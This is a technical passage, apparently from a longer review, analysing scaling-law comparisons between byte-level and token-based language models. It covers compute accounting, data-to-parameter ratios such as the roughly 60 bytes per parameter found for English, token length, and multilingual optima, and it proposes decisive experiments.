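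### What the output layer does to comparisons at equal compute

At the smallest and largest budgets, the baseline and AU-Net 2 were trained on the same amount of text to within 1%. They also used about the same compute outside the output layer, as the k² rule is meant to ensure. But the output layer raised the smallest baseline's total compute by 73% and the largest one's by 8%. Runs with the same budget label therefore differ in total compute, especially at small budgets. The smallest baseline used 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the smallest AU-Net 2 used 1.1 × 10¹⁹.

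A graph of scores against full compute would account for this. A graph against compute without the output layer would make the small baselines look more efficient than they are. By the C4 constants used earlier, 73% more compute at a fixed ratio lowers the reducible loss by about 9%, while 8% more lowers it by little more than 1%. The baseline's apparent advantage would therefore shrink as the models grew, and AU-Net could seem to catch up even if its relative efficiency never changed. The baseline's scaling line would also be about 7% shallower than on a graph of full compute.

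The drift in the ratio γ matters much less here than miscounting the compute. With the same constants, moving from a γ of 5.8 to 9.3 raises the reducible loss by about 1%.

### Labels that do not match the ratios

*From Bytes to Ideas* gives the ratio for the scaling study as 2 at the end of one section and 10 at the start of the next. The recalculation supports 10. The 2 probably means twice a base ratio of 5, because the appendix uses the names "dm1" and "dm8" for runs that the main tables label 5 and 40.

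The paper also compares models trained on equal amounts of text and labels each group with a single ratio. The table gives γ recalculated in Llama 3 tokens, with the output layer included. The scores are percentages, and random guessing on MMLU scores 25%.

| Model | Labelled γ | Recalculated γ | Compute (FLOPs) | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *60 billion tokens of text* | | | | | | |
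| Plain byte transformer | 10 | 0.9 | 4 × 10²¹ | 63.0 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Token-based baseline | 10 | 6.0 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 63.6 | 26.2 | 26.3 |
| AU-Net 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 64.2 | 24.8 | 20.4 |
| AU-Net 3 | 10 | 6.0 | 7 × 10²⁰ | 67.4 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| AU-Net 4 | 10 | 5.0 | 8 × 10²⁰ | 66.4 | 26.3 | 15.5 |
| *370 billion tokens of text* | | | | | | |
| Token-based baseline | 40 | 37 | 4 × 10²¹ | 70.2 | 27.0 | 37.2 |
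| AU-Net 2 | 40 | 47 | 3 × 10²¹ | 69.9 | 28.8 | 32.5 |
| AU-Net 3 | 40 | 36 | 4 × 10²¹ | 72.9 | 28.0 | 39.1 |
| AU-Net 4 | 40 | 29 | 5 × 10²¹ | 73.7 | 31.7 | 35.5 |

The 60-billion-token baseline has a γ of about 6, or 7 without the output layer, so excluding that layer does not explain the baseline's label of 10. The example in the previous section gave 5.45 because it used rounded figures. The plain byte transformer's γ is about 1 because it used far more compute on the same text. The labels are best read as names for groups of models trained on equal data.

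### Whether 10 is twice the Kaplan optimum

Videau and colleagues describe a ratio of 10 as roughly twice the optimum found by Kaplan and colleagues, whose fitted formulas for the best model size and amount of data are

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × P^0.73

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × P^0.27

where P is compute in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With F taken as 6N, the best γ is about 2.6 × P^(−0.46). This is 6.9 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 0.29 at 10²², so a ratio of 10 goes from 1.4 times the optimum to 35 times. The description is right only near 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

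The optimum in *DeepSeek LLM* fits the description better. A γ of 10 is 2.5 times that optimum at the bottom of the range and 3.4 times at the top. It is also three times the γ implied by 20 tokens per parameter, so the models are moderately over-trained. Under the formula refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, training at three times the best ratio takes about a tenth more compute to reach the same loss.

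### Results of the scaling study

Both versions of AU-Net roughly matched the baseline on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and the factual questions in Natural Questions. On TriviaQA they started behind, but AU-Net 3 caught up at 10²² FLOPs. On MMLU and GSM8K both were still behind at that budget. Scores on most benchmarks stayed near chance at first, then rose quickly and levelled off. On MMLU and GSM8K, the rise seemed to begin later for AU-Net. The team suggests that deep hierarchies may help more at larger scales, but the runs stop at too small a scale to test this. GSM8K is also a poor test because the training text contains very little mathematics.

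Matching the baseline is better than what plain byte models usually achieve. Lee and colleagues found that byte models start behind token-based ones at equal compute, and that the gap begins to close only as compute approaches 10²² FLOPs.

The MMLU result was different for a separate pair of larger models. AU-Net 2, with 7.9 billion parameters, scored 51.1%, and a baseline with 7.5 billion scored 49.6%. The paper presents this as a comparison on 200 billion tokens of text with a ratio of 5. But the training steps and batch sizes it lists imply that AU-Net read 22% more text than the baseline, and it used about 26% more compute. Since MMLU scores rise steeply around this budget, the extra training may account for AU-Net's lead.

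### A rule in use, without a test of it

The scaling study uses a constant γ but does not test whether keeping it constant is necessary. All 36 runs have the same target ratio, and there is no second series of runs in which the ratio drifts. The study also does not check whether a curve fitted to the smaller runs predicts the results of the larger ones. The baseline's ratio drifts by accident, but too little to serve as a test, since the expected effect on the reducible loss is about 1%.

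The fixed ratio still made the study much simpler, because formulas fitted to models of at most 500 million parameters could supply the batch size and learning rate for models ten times larger.

Using a single ratio also limits the comparison between architectures, because the same γ may be closer to the optimum for one than for the other. Wang and colleagues found that compute-optimal byte models generally use more bytes of text per parameter than compute-optimal token-based models. Their byte models were not AU-Nets, so the result may not apply to AU-Net. If it does, a converted ratio that is three times the baseline's optimum could be closer to the optimum for AU-Net.

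Instead of fixing the ratio, Ajroldi and colleagues tuned batch size and learning rate on a grid of model sizes and amounts of data. This takes many more runs than a single ladder at one ratio, but it let them fit a loss formula across ratios. With the coupled law from *Skaling*, which three of the AU-Net authors later helped develop, the typical error for the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.017 for the additive law.

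## Which ratio stays at its optimum when the tokenizer changes

The k² conversion gives a byte model and a token-based model the same text and compute, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't guarantee that either model has the best balance between data and size. To stay at the compute-optimal split after changing the tokenizer, a developer has to decide which ratio to keep fixed: tokens per parameter, bytes per parameter, or γ in one of its two units. For English text, the best evidence favours bytes per parameter.

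### Varying the length of a token

Ordinary tokenizers are awkward for isolating the effect of token length, because longer tokens usually come with a larger vocabulary and therefore larger embedding tables. Limisiewicz and colleagues at Meta avoided this problem by using BLT, which groups bytes into patches that play the role of tokens. A new patch begins wherever uncertainty about the next byte exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold makes the patches longer without changing the number of parameters. Here k is the average patch length in bytes.

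The team trained 988 BLT models with k set to 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12. It also trained 320 models with ordinary tokenizers, from single characters (k = 1.01) to SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words (k = 6.16). The tokenizers in between included Llama 3's and two versions of it with 75% and 90% of the vocabulary disabled, which shortened the average token to 4.16 and 3.71 bytes respectively. Compute budgets ranged from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Every training sequence covered 8,192 bytes, so longer tokens did not give a model more context.

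For each budget and each k, the team trained models of several sizes, each on as much text as the budget allowed. The loss in bits per byte followed a parabola when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of text. Its lowest point gives the best amount of text, B\*, and the corresponding model size, N\*. The team then fitted the law

B\* = B₀ × C^α × k^β

The exponents α and β in this law differ from those in the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. N counts only the main network's parameters, excluding the embeddings and BLT's byte-level layers.

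### What the exponents mean

Training compute is about 6NB ÷ k, as before. Solving for N and dividing B\* by the result gives the best number of bytes per parameter:

ρ\* = 6B₀² × C^(2α−1) × k^(2β−1)

If both exponents are 0.5, compute and k drop out and ρ\* is constant. Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to process each byte, and β describes how best to use the compute saved.

| β | Best use of the savings | Ratio that stays constant |
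|---|---|---|
| 0 | a larger model, same text | γ in bytes |
| 0.5 | equal growth of model and text | bytes per parameter |
| 1 | more text, same model | tokens per parameter and γ in tokens |

The fitted values, with 95% confidence intervals, are close to the middle row:

| | BLT models | Ordinary tokenizers |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.475 (0.467 to 0.483) | 0.501 (0.471 to 0.532) |
| β | 0.479 (0.458 to 0.500) | 0.446 (0.387 to 0.506) |
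| B₀ | 11.1 (7.7 to 16.0) | 2.8 (0.7 to 11.0) |

Both intervals for β are far from 0 and 1. According to the BLT fit, going from 1 to 12 bytes per token lowers the best number of bytes per parameter by only 10% but lowers the best number of tokens per parameter by a factor of 13.

### About 60 bytes per parameter for English

At 10²⁰ FLOPs, loss was lowest at 62.1 bytes per parameter for BLT, 58.8 for ordinary tokenizers and 60.0 for a version of BLT with equal-length patches. The optimal ratio is less certain than these similar values suggest, because the fitted laws give about 69 for BLT and 44 for ordinary tokenizers at the same budget and 4.57 bytes per token. These differences have little practical effect, since the loss changes little near the optimum.

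With the Llama 3 tokenizer, 60 bytes per parameter is about 13 tokens per parameter, excluding embeddings. This is lower than the usual rule of 20 but close to the 10 to 12 reported in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which found no significant trend in the ratio with compute. Pagnoni and colleagues had no measured optimum for BLT when they designed it, so they gave each BLT model the same text and the same size of main network as a token-based counterpart, which amounts to matching bytes per parameter. The compute-optimal data they list, based on Llama 3's scaling law, is 103 to 111 bytes per parameter, nearly twice the later estimate of 60.

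The law's compute formula covers only the main network, which weakens the main result. In a BLT model whose main network has 16 layers, that network uses 93% of the compute per byte at k = 1 but only 51% at k = 12, and the byte-level layers use the rest. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the constant ratio is clearer above 10²⁰ FLOPs, where the main network dominates, so they expect it to hold at larger scales. A design that spends more of its compute on byte-level layers could have a different optimal ratio.

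### Why a matched γ misses the optimum

With F taken as 6N per token, γ is ρk ÷ 6 in bytes, as shown earlier, and ρ ÷ (6k) in tokens. The table applies these formulas at 60 bytes per parameter.

| Bytes per token (k) | Bytes per parameter | Tokens per parameter | γ in tokens | γ in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 4.57 | 60 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 60 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 80 |

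Neither γ stays constant at the optimum. As tokens get longer, one falls and the other rises, so a developer who keeps either ratio when changing tokenizers will miss the optimum, in a direction that depends on which ratio is kept. Suppose a model with 4.57 bytes per token is at its optimum of 60 bytes per parameter. The next table shows where a model with a different k ends up if the developer keeps one of the ratios.

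| New k | Bytes per parameter, same γ in tokens | Bytes per parameter, same γ in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 274 |
| 8 | 105 | 34 |

Under the refitted formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, missing the optimal ratio by a factor of 1.75, as in the second row, takes about 3% more compute, and missing it by a factor of 4.57, as in the first row, takes about 20% more.

This affects how to interpret comparisons at equal compute. A plain byte Transformer with the same γ in bytes and the same compute budget as a token-based model trains on the same text with about a quarter of the parameters. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues described earlier, the byte model with 180 million parameters trained on about 1,040 bytes per parameter, 17 times the optimum of 60, while the token-based model trained on 262, about four times the optimum. Some of the byte model's lower accuracy may therefore come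 from its size rather than from reading bytes. Comparing the designs at their best requires choosing the split of compute between parameters and data separately for each.

### A slow drift with compute

The BLT fit implies that the best ratio falls slightly as compute grows. With α = 0.475, the exponent 2α − 1 is −0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplies ρ\* by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11% (confidence interval 8% to 14%). From 10²⁰ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, the best ratio would fall by 44%, for example from 62 to 35 bytes per parameter. A developer who ignored the drift over that range would need only about 3% more compute to reach the same loss.

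The drift may not be real. The fit for ordinary tokenizers shows almost no drift, and its interval runs from a fall of 12% to a rise of 16% per tenfold increase. Limisiewicz and colleagues also used the same learning rate and batch size for every model. Porian and colleagues found that tuning such settings for each model size removed an apparent fall in the best ratio, so it might do the same here.

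### The best token length

Some token lengths can reach a lower loss than others even when the best ratio is the same for all of them. The table gives the lowest loss any BLT model reached at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| Bytes per token | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (bits per byte) | 1.016 | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.975 | 0.999 |

The fitted optimum falls slowly with compute, from about 3.7 bytes per token at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 3.3 at 2 × 10²¹. Among ordinary tokenizers, the Llama 3 tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled did slightly worse than the original at small budgets and slightly better at the largest one (0.8466 against 0.8479 bits per byte). The difference at the largest budget is too small to mean much alone, but it agrees with the fitted trend.

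This matters for forecasts because a ladder normally uses the same tokenizer at every scale. By the BLT formula, a token length of 4.57 bytes adds about 0.002 bits per byte to the loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the trend continued to 10²⁵ FLOPs, far beyond the data, the increase would be about 0.013. The largest models' losses would then lie slightly above a line fitted to the small ones, even if the ratio were held constant.

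An earlier study, *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models should have larger vocabularies and hence longer tokens. Limisiewicz and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to embedding tables. In the earlier study, a larger vocabulary meant a larger table, which takes up a much greater share of a small model's resources than of a large one's. In their own study, the resources the tables needed hardly depended on token length.

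Longer tokens reduce the compute needed to run a model, but using a smaller model may be a better way to reduce it. At the largest compute budget, a BLT model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4-byte patches needed about as much compute per byte to run as one with 6.7 billion parameters and 8-byte patches. The smaller model scored 70.6% on HellaSwag, compared with 68.6% for the larger one.

### Other languages and padded English

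If bytes were exactly the right unit, the best ratio would be the same in every language. To test this, Limisiewicz and colleagues trained separate BLT models on five other languages at 10²⁰ FLOPs. They also trained models on the padded English mentioned earlier, in which half the bytes are dummies. The table's second column gives the number of bytes needed to express the same content, relative to English. The fourth column divides the best ratio by that number to convert it to English-equivalent bytes.

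| Text | Relative length | Best bytes per parameter | In English-equivalent bytes | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 62 | 62 | 3.7 |
| French | 1.2 | 58 | 48 | 4.2 |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 61 | 44 | 5.1 |
| Arabic | 1.6 | 76 | 47 | 4.6 |
| Russian | 2.0 | 96 | 48 | 5.7 |
| English, padded | 2.0 | 91 | 46 | 7.0 |
| Hindi | 2.6 | 96 | 37 | 8.1 |

Padded English is the cleanest test because its content is unchanged. If the patches also become twice as long, the main network processes the same content in the same number of steps, so the best model size and the best amount of content should not change. The optimal number of bytes per parameter should then double to 124. If only the number of bytes mattered, it should stay at 62. The measured optimum is 91, about halfway between the two. One possible reason it falls short of 124 is that BLT's byte-level layers still have to process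 the dummy bytes, so extra text takes more compute.

The best number of bytes per parameter varies by a factor of about 1.7 across natural languages, whether the bytes are raw or English-equivalent. Some of this variation may come from the training text, since the English models were trained on a different web corpus from the others. Bytes per parameter is therefore a good ratio to keep fixed when changing the tokenizer for one language, but its best value is not universal. Code and mathematics, which the study did not test, could also have different optima.

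Developers of multilingual models may not need a separate ratio for each language. The team also trained models on all six languages together, with more bytes for languages that take more bytes to express the same content. The best ratio for the loss on each language then ranged only from 69 to 78 bytes per parameter.

### Byte Transformers that seem to need more text

A result from Wang and colleagues seems to contradict the constant ratio. In their experiments, the best byte Transformers used about 3.2 times as many bytes of text per parameter as the best token-based ones with the same compute, though their introduction puts this multiple at 1.5 to 3. The tokenizer averaged 4.56 bytes per token, so the BLT fit would predict a difference of only about 7%.

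The byte models, but not the token-based ones, used token superposition, the averaging of four-byte groups described earlier. Only the byte models had hash embeddings, extra tables that supply a vector for each recent group of five to eight bytes.

Token superposition is not specific to bytes. Peng, Gigant and Quesnelle (2026), in *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition*, developed it for ordinary token-based models and found gains at sizes from 270 million to 10 billion parameters. Their results for a model with 3 billion parameters show how it changes the value of text:

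| Training method | Tokens read | GPU-hours | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42 billion | 247 | 2.808 |
| Superposition for 30% of steps | 105 billion | 247 | 2.676 |
| Standard | 75 billion | 443 | 2.677 |

The run with superposition used 105 billion tokens but ended at the same loss as a standard run on 75 billion. It processed about 75 billion of its tokens in averaged groups, so each of these was equivalent to roughly 0.6 of a token processed normally, and took a sixth of the compute. Text that takes less compute but contributes less to training should raise the best number of bytes per parameter, whatever the tokenizer.

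At equal compute, a plain byte Transformer trains on only about a quarter as much text as a token-based one, so it has more to gain from processing text faster. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle, 2026) tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter byte model. The model combined every four bytes into one position for the first 50,000 steps, then returned to normal training. It soon overtook a model trained on single bytes throughout. Information about where tokens begin or end also helped, but a larger set of input embeddings made little difference. Much of the advantage of tokens therefore seems to come from training on more text for the same compute.

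Wang and colleagues also fitted a separate scaling law for each training method and each kind of model, so the two kinds can be compared under the same method. The table gives the optimal bytes per parameter calculated from those fits. Its parameter counts exclude the output layer, which is much larger in token-based models, whereas the team's own counts include it.

| Byte models | Token-based models | Compute (FLOPs) | Best ratio, bytes | Best ratio, tokens | Bytes ÷ tokens |
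|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both additions | Standard | 10¹⁹ | 164 | 50 | 3.3 |
| Both additions | Standard | 10²⁰ | 118 | 42 | 2.8 |
| Standard | Standard | 10¹⁹ | 52 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Standard | Standard | 10²⁰ | 38 | 42 | 0.9 |
| Both additions | Both additions | 10¹⁹ | 164 | 110 | 1.5 |
| Both additions | Both additions | 10²⁰ | 118 | 90 | 1.3 |

The large difference disappears when both kinds of model get standard training, which agrees well with the constant ratio found by Limisiewicz and colleagues. When both are trained with the two additions, the optimum for byte models is still 1.3 to 1.5 times as much text per parameter. Most of the reported factor of 3.2 therefore comes from training the two kinds of model differently.

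Uncounted parameters may explain some of what remains. The hash tables have 131,072 rows in total, each as wide as the network. In the best byte model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, they hold about 113 million parameters, almost as many as the 116 million that the team counts. Including them would lower that model's ratio from 164 to about 83 bytes per parameter. The tables need little arithmetic, so leaving them out is reasonable for estimating compute, but they give the model more capacity to store information.

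The fits are also too imprecise to resolve a difference of 1.3. For token-based models, adding superposition alone raises the calculated optimum from 50 to 63 at 10¹⁹ FLOPs but lowers it from 42 to 31 at 10²⁰. There is no obvious reason for the method to have opposite effects at the two budgets, so errors in the fitted constants are a more likely explanation.

### An experiment that would decide

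A decisive test would be to train byte- and token-based Transformers of the same design on the same text, with and without superposition. Either both kinds or neither would have hash embeddings, and the experimenters would include the same layers in both parameter counts. At each of several budgets, they would train a range of model sizes, tune the learning rate for each size and tokenizer, and find the lowest loss. If bytes are the right unit, both kinds of model should have the same best number of bytes per parameter under the same training method. If the best number were still higher for byte models than for token models with superposition, but not without it, the developer would have to measure the ratio again for each training method.

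The optimal ratio is hard to measure precisely because, by the formula above, a ratio 1.3 times too high requires only about 0.6% more compute. The test therefore needs many runs around each minimum and confidence intervals for the ratio itself. Wang and colleagues already have runs for all four combinations of the two additions, for both bytes and tokens. Refitting their laws to random resamples of those runs would show, with almost no extra compute, whether the remaining factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is larger than the error.

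A second experiment could separate the effect of byte count from that of content by padding English text with different numbers of dummy bytes and lengthening the patches in proportion. The byte-level layers would have to take the same share of compute each time. If content is what matters, the best number of bytes per parameter should rise in proportion to the length of the padded text.
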